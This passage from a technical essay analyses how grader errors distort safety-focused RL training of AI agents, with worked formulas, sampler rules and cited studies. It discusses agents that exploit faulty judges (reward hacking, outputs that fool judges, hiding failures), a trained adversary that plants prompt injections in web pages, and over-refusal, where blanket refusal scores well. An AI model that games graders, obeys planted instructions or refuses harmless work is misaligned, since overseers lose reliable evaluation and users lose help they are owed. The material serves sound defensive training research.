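Even a large spot check can leave the false-pass rate $m$ uncertain. If the agent fails 2% of the time, 300 random runs include only about six real failures. Even if the grader catches all six, the 95% upper bound on $m$ is still 39%. A better test uses runs that are known failures. Developers could take them from earlier versions of the agent or from an agent told to obey the attacker, and they can test an environment checker on deliberately wrong final states. But old failures may not look like new ones, particularly if the agent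 has learned to hide what it did.

### Correcting the failure rate

With estimates of both error rates, a developer can solve the earlier equation for the true failure rate:

$$f = \frac{o-a}{1-a-m}.$$

In the tenth category, the observed rate $o$ is 31.4%, the false-fail rate $a$ is 30% and $m$ is zero. The corrected rate is $0.014/0.7 = 2\%$, which is the true value. Cai and colleagues apply the same correction to individual rewards, but those rewards score passes rather than failures, so the correction subtracts the false-pass rate instead.

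In practice, $a$ and $m$ are estimates, and small mistakes in them can have large effects. If $\Delta$ stands for the error in each quantity, then approximately

$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta o-(1-f)\,\Delta a+f\,\Delta m}{1-a-m}.$$

The denominator is Youden's index $J$. With a perfect grader, an error of 3 percentage points in the observed rate produces a 3-point error in the corrected rate. The corrected rate's error grows to 4.3 points at $J = 0.7$ and 15 points at $J = 0.2$. In Wang and Gao's audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a $J$ of only 0.13 on R-Judge, where the same error would grow to 23 points and make the corrected rate almost useless.

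The correction is imprecise even in the ten-category example. If the developer estimates $a$ from 30 acceptable runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which becomes about 12 points in the corrected rate. With 300 acceptable runs, the corrected rate's standard error is still almost 4 points, so the developer couldn't tell a true failure rate of 2% from one of 6%.

Reading recorded failures is much more efficient when real failures are rare. If 2 of 30 recorded failures in the tenth category are real, the estimated rate of real failures is $2/30 \times 31.4\% = 2.1\%$, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 6.9%. This estimate counts only the failures the grader caught, so the developer still has to divide it by $1-m$.

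Error rates measured early in training can also become outdated, so *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring them on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training. Suppose the agent learns to avoid most false fails, so $a$ drops from 30% to 10%. With a true failure rate of 2%, the observed rate would be 11.8%, and correcting it with the old $a$ would give −26%. A clearly negative result is therefore a sign that the grader's error rates need to be measured again.

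### Two warning signs

Some signs of a broken grader are visible in training records without reading the model's responses. One is a failure rate that stays nearly flat while the category's sampling share rises. Late in training, for example, the tenth category's share grows from 43% to 64%, but its observed failure rate drops by only about 2 points.

The grader may be correct and the task still too hard, so that every run fails in most groups and the model learns nothing from extra practice. *Checking the Checkers* notes that groups with identical rewards are common even when the verifier is correct. The category's share can still rise as other categories improve, because the shares must sum to one.

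The mix of verdicts within each group helps distinguish a hard category from a broken grader. If the grader randomly fails 30% of acceptable runs and the agent truly fails 2% of the time, about 95% of groups of eight will contain both passes and fails. These mixed groups appear to give the agent plenty to learn from, so a failure rate that barely moves suggests a bad grader. If almost every group fails completely, the scenarios may be too hard or broken.

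A known-good reference run can often show whether a category is hard or its grader is broken. For each scenario, developers save one run that a person has confirmed as acceptable, then grade it before training and after every change to the grader or the tools. If the reference run fails, either the grader is wrong or something has changed since the person approved it. Rajan's check of model-written tests against known correct solutions worked the same way.

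A reference run can also fail without a bug in the grader. The designers may have tightened the standard, or someone may have repaired a tool that used to allow a forbidden action, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did in the telecom simulation. A judge's verdict can also vary by chance, so it makes sense to grade the reference run several times. If the run passes, the grader accepts at least one good solution but could still reject others.

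Neither sign would reveal a judge whose scores have trained the agent to stop giving warnings. To catch this, developers could include a warning in the reference run and track how often the agent warns users.

### Finding bad scenarios from response patterns

Researchers have also developed ways to find invalid test questions by comparing many models' answers. These methods can help people choose which scenarios to read first.

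*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) assumes that a benchmark's average score measures a single ability. If so, models that do well overall should be more likely to answer any given question correctly, and results on different questions should be positively correlated. A question whose results have low or negative correlations with the others is suspect. People reviewed 50 flagged questions from each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws.

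One of the nine was AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. A flagged prompt asked for a story about a scheming businesswoman, using the slang word "bird" for her. Models that wrote about actual birds got better safety scores than models that understood the slang. A sampler using those scores would give more training to agents that had understood the prompt.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often. They estimate each model's ability, then fit two curves to the results on each question. One curve assumes that a sufficiently strong model would always match the answer key ($d=1$), and the other assumes that it never would ($d=0$). The score for question $i$ is the difference in how well the curves fit:

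$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d=0)-\ell_i(d=1),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher for a better fit. A positive score suggests that the answer key is wrong.

In a test with 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 questions the method scored highest had wrong labels, not counting questions with no clear right answer. GPT-5.4 supplied the reference labels by combining the judgments of several strong models, so the 95% may be too high if those models share mistakes. The method also can't always distinguish a wrong answer key from a hard question that strong models get wrong in the same way.

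These methods need many different models. Precision among Land and Bikel's top 100 questions fell from 98% with 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, simply ranking questions by how many models disagreed with the key did slightly better, at 75%. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. Saved versions of a single agent would be a poor substitute because they probably make many of the same mistakes.

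Response patterns are better suited to finding isolated broken scenarios than to finding bugs that depend on how one agent writes. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) limits its method to questions that are bad for everyone and excludes those that go wrong only for certain groups. A judge that misreads one agent's warnings would cause the second kind of problem. Safety questions also tend to provide less information. Land and Bikel had to drop questions that every model answered the same way, and a large share of those were safety questions.

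### A schedule for 300 readings

Splitting 300 readings evenly across ten categories gives 30 per category. If people spot-check those 30 and find no errors, the category's error rate is probably below about 10%. But that is a 95% bound for one category, and across all ten there is up to a 40% chance that at least one bound is wrong. To be 95% confident in all ten at once, the developer would have to raise the bound to about 16%.

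Using all 300 readings at once would also miss how the evidence changes during training. In the tenth category, false fails make up 31% of recorded failures when the true failure rate is 40%, 55% when it is 20% and 73% when it is 10%. The same number of readings therefore reveals more about false fails after the agent has improved. By then, however, the sampler has already moved some training to the wrong place. One reasonable compromise is to spread the readings out and keep some in reserve:

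| When | Readings | What to read |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sampler changes any shares | 100 | 5 recorded failures and 5 passes per category |
| When the average observed failure rate has halved | 50 | 5 recorded failures per category |
| When a reading or warning sign raises suspicion | 70 | 10 recorded failures from each suspect category, then conflicts between graders |
| Before release | 80 | 8 passes per category |

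No published study has tested this schedule or the thresholds that follow, so they are a starting point. If a category has fewer failures than planned, reviewers can use the spare readings on cases that passed.

If two or more of a category's five recorded failures are false fails, that should trigger ten more readings from that category. When the true failure rate is 20%, the tenth category would reach this threshold 86% of the time.

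If at least five of the ten additional failures are false, the developer should return the category to an equal share, which is 10% here, and freeze it there, because its current share may already be inflated. When a share $s$ of recorded failures is false and the grader misses no real ones, the observed failure rate is $f/(1-s)$, where $f$ is the real failure rate. At $s = 0.5$, the proportional rule gives the category twice the weight that its real failures justify. A category in which 20% of recorded failures are false would reach the five-failure threshold about 3% of the time.

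A confirmed false pass should also freeze the category's share at the larger of its current share and an equal share, so that the sampler can't undersample it. In the earlier example of a grader that misses 90% of failures, a sample of five passes would include at least one false pass 90% of the time. Rarer false passes also matter by the end of training, but even if all eight passes read from a category are clean, 31% of its passes could still be false. If all 80 final readings are clean, the average false-pass rate across the ten categories is probably below 4%, although one category could be much worse.

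If the reference run fails on a single scenario, the developer can remove that scenario until someone finds the cause, but shouldn't freeze the whole category because of it. After repairing a grader, the developer should regrade saved runs, including known failures, and read ten newly recorded failures. If at most two of the ten are false failures and the known failures still fail, the category can return to normal sampling.

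## Sampling and reward rules that limit the damage

Repairing a grader takes time, and some bugs go unnoticed for a whole training run. Developers can limit the damage by changing how verdicts affect the sampling shares, the set of scenarios or the reward. Each change helps with some errors and has its own drawback.

| Remedy | What it limits | What it gives up | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
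| Cap on a category's share | Runaway shares | Practice on truly hard categories | Similar weight limit used in math, without a faulty grader |
| Floor under each share | Starvation through false passes | Some runs on mastered categories | None with a faulty grader |
| Corrected failure rates | False difficulty, if error rates are known | Labeling time | None, only proposed |
| Learning-progress weights | Steady false fails | Categories where the agent is stuck | Tested, but not with a faulty grader |
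| Filtering | Broken scenarios | Some very hard scenarios | Used in a large run alongside many other methods |
| Paired runs | Tasks that fail even without an attack | Attacks on tasks the agent can't yet do | Used for web agents, effect not isolated |
| Separate benign rewards | Blanket refusal | Runs spent on harmless requests | Tested in chat, with other changes |
| Noise correction | Random errors | Stability when errors are frequent | Tested with known errors in math |
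| Trusted grader on some steps | Exploitable false passes | Time or money | Tested with known errors in arithmetic |

### Caps, floors and other sampler rules

In the ten-category example, once the true failure rate reaches 2% everywhere, false fails keep the tenth category's observed failure rate at 31.4%. The observed rate would be the same if all the graders were accurate but the agent truly failed 31.4% of runs in that category and had stopped improving there. A good sampler would give the category about 10% of the training in the first case and much more in the second.

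| Rule | Share with a faulty grader | Share if truly hard |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, no limits | 64% | 64% |
| Proportional, 20% cap | 20% | 20% |
| Proportional, 5% floor | 55% | 55% |
| Proportional to corrected failure rates | 10% | 64% |
| Learning progress | 7% | 0% |

(For the last row, the true failure rate has just fallen from 5% to 2% in every category except the truly hard one.)

With a 20% cap, each of the other categories loses only about one percentage point of training to the bug. The cap is even more useful with the cumulative exponential rule, which gave the tenth category 97.5% after 200 updates. But under the cap, a truly hard category gets less than a third of the practice it would otherwise get. The cap also applies to each category separately, so three buggy categories could still take 60% together.

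A 5% floor for each category barely limits the buggy one, because the other nine floors reserve only 45% of the training and leave up to 55% for it. The floor helps more when a grader passes responses that should fail. When a grader missed 90% of failures, the proportional rule gave its category 1.1% of the training, which a floor would raise to 5%.

A neglected category may stop improving without getting worse. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model for coding and other agent tasks. For about a quarter of the reinforcement-learning run, Beam trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its scores on software-engineering benchmarks stayed level. This is only weak evidence that neglected safety skills would also hold steady, because resistance to attacks might fade more easily than programming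 skill.

Sampling by corrected failure rate is the only rule in the table that separates the two cases, but it depends on good estimates of the grader's errors. If the tenth category's corrected rate were 4 percentage points too high, a typical error even with 300 labeled acceptable runs, its share would rise from 10% to 25%. If the rate were 4 points too low, it would be negative, and the category would get no training unless the sampler also had a floor.

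Sampling by learning progress limits training on the buggy tenth category because practice doesn't reduce false fails. But once the agent stops improving in every category, the remaining changes in failure rates are mostly chance. Random false fails make the tenth category's rate fluctuate more than the others, so it would get about a quarter of the training by chance. The rule also stops training on a truly hard category when the agent is stuck, which is a serious drawback if that category contains the most dangerous attack.

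### Regret and unsolvable tasks

Automatic generation of training environments raises a similar problem. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis et al., 2020) points out that an adversary rewarded only for making an agent fail can build tasks that no agent could solve. The paper's method instead rewards the adversary for regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. It estimates regret by having a second agent attempt the same tasks and comparing the two scores. If a task is impossible, both agents fail and the estimated regret is zero.

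A failure-prioritized sampler could use the same comparison. Suppose the grader has the same error rates for both agents, and let $o_1$ and $o_2$ be their observed failure rates and $f_1$ and $f_2$ their true ones. Then

$$o_1-o_2 = (1-a-m)(f_1-f_2) = J(f_1-f_2),$$

and the constant false-fail rate cancels. If the second agent truly fails 1% of runs in every category and the first fails 2%, the tenth category's share drops to 7%.

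This doesn't work if the grader's errors depend on how an agent writes. In the mail scenario, an agent that warns users about attacks would seem to have high regret compared with one that never does. The sampler would then give that agent more practice under the judge that discourages warnings. The comparison also misses categories that both agents find equally hard.

Beukman and colleagues showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) that the adversary can keep choosing tasks on which regret can't fall any further, so learning stalls even if the agent could still improve on other tasks. A grader bug that affected only one of the two agents could stall learning in the same way.

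### Removing scenarios that always fail

Filtering removes suspect scenarios. Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million for Beam's final run. It excluded tasks that the model almost always failed or almost always solved. It also tried to find tasks that only looked hard, for instance because a website was unreachable or a time limit was too strict. After each round of experiments, it read runs and removed more tasks.

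Some of these checks don't depend on the agent. For tasks in a command-line terminal, a reference solution had to earn full reward in all five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five. For software tasks, judge models examined groups of runs with no successes to decide whether the task was hard or its instructions, environment or grading was broken.

Failure alone doesn't prove that a task is broken. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent on tasks written by another model. They note that a task the agent has never solved may still be possible, but they gave the task-writing model no reward for such tasks.

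In safety training, this kind of filter could remove the scenarios that matter most. Suppose a set of 1,000 scenarios includes 50 broken ones and 20 with a severe attack that the agent resists 10% of the time. Removing every scenario that fails all eight of its runs would eliminate the 50 broken scenarios, but also about nine of the 20 severe ones. With 32 runs per scenario, the filter would remove fewer than one severe scenario on average. But if the agent never resists an attack, the filter will remove that scenario no matter how many runs there are.

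Judge-based filters also discard good scenarios. In one review of software tasks, Reflection had a model judge each of three criteria three times, and any valid negative judgment removed the task. If each judgment wrongly rejected 5% of sound tasks and the errors were independent, the review would discard 37% of sound tasks. The real loss would probably be smaller because a model's errors on the same task tend to be correlated. Reflection could tolerate such losses, but a developer with 67 scenarios in a risk category might not be able to.

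A safer approach is to set aside scenarios that always fail and test the grader on a known-good reference run for each. A run that passes can also be used for training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, 2026) trained chat models on written safe responses to harmful prompts alongside GRPO, which gave the models something to learn from even when every sampled response was unsafe. They did not use the responses to test graders, so using reference runs for both purposes remains a proposal.

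Their method could also make grader errors worse, because it pairs the runs with the highest and lowest advantages in each group and trains only on the pairs with the largest gaps. If all eight runs in a group are acceptable and the grader wrongly fails one, the pair containing that run ranks first.

### Comparing runs with and without an attack

Hashmi and colleagues also trained an adversary, a model that plants instructions in web pages to distract the agent from its task. If the adversary earned a reward whenever the agent failed, it would get credit for tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. They therefore compared runs with and without the attack:

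1. The agent attempts a task several times without an attack, and a judge grades each run.
2. The adversary writes an instruction and chooses when to plant it.
3. A model that simulates websites replays each clean run up to that point and adds the instruction to the page.
4. The agent continues, and the judge grades the result.

The adversary gets credit only for a "success flip", which requires that the judge accepted the clean run, the instruction appeared on the page and the judge rejected the attacked run. For clean run i, let $c_i$, $v_i$ and $b_i$ equal 1 when these three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Before a penalty for repetitive attacks, the reward is

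$$R_A = \frac{\sum_i c_i v_i b_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

If the judge accepts three of four clean runs and two of those three flip, the reward is 2/3. If the judge accepts none, training drops the task.

A sampler could use flip rates instead of failure rates, although Hashmi and colleagues didn't try this. If the tenth category's false fails came from 30% of its scenarios failing every run, those scenarios would drop out and the category would return to a 10% share. If the false fails were random, flip rates wouldn't help, because the judge would still reject 30% of the attacked runs in which the agent behaved well.

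Subtracting fail-to-pass flips from pass-to-fail flips would help with random errors. In Hashmi and colleagues' evaluation, 29.1% of paired runs changed from pass to fail under attack and 5.5% changed from fail to pass, so the observed failure rate rose by 23.6 percentage points. Random errors add equally to both kinds of flip and cancel on average, leaving the true increase multiplied by $J$. If all the tenth category's true failures came from attacks, its share would be 7%.

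Neither version removes errors that the attack triggers. In the mail scenario, a clean run contains no planted instruction, so the agent has nothing to warn about and passes. In the attacked run, the agent ignores the instruction and warns the user, but the judge wrongly fails it, and this counts as a success flip. Hashmi and colleagues found that in 13.4% of the changes from pass to fail, the agent took the same actions in both runs and only its final message differed.

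They also didn't check whether tasks were still possible after the attack, so the adversary could earn a reward by making a task impossible, which is the problem regret was meant to solve. The adversary attacked only tasks that the agent solved at least half the time without an attack, so training left out attacks on harder tasks.

The paired comparison sets only the adversary's reward. The agent learns from the judge's ordinary verdicts, so false fails can still discourage good behavior.

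After the full training process, the agent completed 57.5% of tasks against the trained adversaries, up from 48.1%. Against Kimi-K3, a stronger model that was not part of training, completion rose from 23.0% to 30.7%. Hashmi and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the paired reward. They also used a judge to decide whether each attacked run succeeded, which matters because in their tests without attacks, before training, the judge accepted 74.9% of runs in the simulator, but a code-based check passed only 25.6% in a real browser. Part of the gap arose because the browser rejected badly formed actions that the simulator allowed.

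### Rewarding help with harmless requests

Rewarding useful answers to harmless requests can make blanket refusal earn less than careful behavior, if training includes enough of these requests. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 30% of a careful agent's runs on attacks but always accepts a refusal. If a fraction $b$ of training consists of harmless requests, on which only useful answers earn a reward, the careful agent's average reward is $0.7(1-b)+b$. An agent that refuses everything averages $1-b$, which is higher when $b$ is below 23%.

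A failure-prioritized sampler could push $b$ below that level, because the agent rarely fails on harmless requests. Developers can prevent this by holding the share of harmless requests constant and letting the sampler allocate only the rest. The usefulness check also has to work, unlike the AgentDojo banking check that always passed.

Chen and colleagues used different reward rules for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmless prompts only, they also penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior. This penalty doesn't depend on a grader, so grader errors can't distort it, but it also preserves any flaws in the original behavior.

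On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ordinary GRPO lowered harmful responses on HarmBench from 52.3% to 18.8% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.4% to 25.6%. Chen and colleagues' method lowered harmful responses to 20.9% and kept refusals of harmless prompts at 0.4%. The other three models they tested refused 0.8% to 6.4% of harmless prompts with ordinary GRPO, so over-refusal isn't inevitable. The method also included the written safe responses, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from treating harmless prompts separately.

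### Correcting rewards for known error rates

Cai and colleagues developed two ways to correct training for random grader errors. The backward correction replaces each reward $r$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-m}{1-a-m}.$$

If the false-fail rate $a$ is 20% and the false-pass rate $m$ is 10%, the reward for a pass becomes 1.29 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.14. Acceptable runs then receive 1 on average and real failures receive 0, as they would with a perfect grader.

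GRPO would normally cancel this correction, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same advantages with or without it. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division and subtract the average of the other runs' rewards. The correction then multiplies the uncorrected differences by $1/J$, which restores the strength of the signal but doesn't change which runs it favors.

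This matters when a sampler responds to the same errors. In the tenth category, $J$ is 0.7, so the correction would make each update about 43% larger. A developer who corrected the rewards but not the failure rates would increase the influence of a category that was already getting too much training.

The forward correction needs only the false-fail rate. It gives each pass a weight of $a$ and each fail a weight of $a-1$. With the same error rates, these are 0.2 and −0.8. Acceptable runs average 0, because $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, while real failures average −0.7. Training therefore pushes against real failures but, on average, not against acceptable runs. This version doesn't divide by $J$, so it is more stable when errors are frequent. But a broken scenario that fails every run no longer has zero advantages. Each run gets a weight of −0.8, and the effect of these weights cancels on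 average but adds noise to individual updates.

Cai and colleagues tested both corrections on math problems with a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-fail rate of 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. The model's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 20.3% before training and 17.6% after training without a correction. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. (*Checking the Checkers* reports 31.2% for the forward correction and 20.4% without one, which differs from Cai and colleagues' own results.)

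The corrections also protected other skills. Uncorrected errors during math training lowered a Llama model's accuracy on a science benchmark from 73.9% to 43.9%, but accuracy stayed near 74% with either correction. Gains were smaller with errors that occurred naturally in a rule-based math checker, where the forward correction raised the average accuracy of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

Both methods assume errors are random. They probably worked in the answer-format test because the checker was informative for every format. Even with 45% false fails, $J$ was 0.35.

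When a question has a wrong answer key, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong answer in the key, so $J$ is −1 for that question. If this affects 10% of questions, the overall false-fail rate is about 10%. On those questions, the forward correction would give correct answers a weight of −0.9 and wrong answers that match the key a weight of +0.1, which still rewards the mistake. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which the forward correction failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

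Errors that depend on the response cause a similar problem. In the mail scenario, where the judge fails three of eight good runs because they contain warnings, the backward correction would make the push against warnings 1.6 times as strong.

### Repairing the grader or consulting a better one

Repairing the grader can remove an error that no correction formula can fix. *Checking the Checkers* found that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys. In Zhang's coding experiment, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false passes.

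A more accurate grader doesn't always improve training much. *Checking the Checkers* describes one math verifier that was far more accurate than a standard checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A partial repair can even make the trained model less accurate. When Cai and colleagues restored the reward for answers whose rejection their small language model had overturned, without also applying the forward correction, three of four models ended up less accurate than with the original checker.

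Repairs may also miss tricks that the agent hasn't found yet. *Checking the Checkers* reviews another experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned a judge on meaningless responses it had wrongly accepted. This prevented all eight training collapses that such responses had caused across two datasets. But a new search still found responses that fooled the repaired judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

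Developers can also use a trusted grader for some training steps and the faulty one for the rest. Egashira and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic experiments. When an exact checker graded every tenth step, models that had stopped improving learned again, though more slowly. Preventing a complete collapse required the exact checker every second step, and even then the models kept producing the phrase that the faulty grader wrongly rewarded.

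That is realistic if the trusted grader is a program, but not if it is a person. Cai and colleagues used 128 problems per step and eight runs per problem, which makes 1,024 runs per step. A person checking every second step over 500 training steps would have to grade 256,000 runs.

Developers need far fewer trusted verdicts if they use them only to set sampling shares. A few hundred can be enough to stop a buggy category's share from growing, though the agent would still learn from the judge's faulty rewards during its remaining practice in that category.
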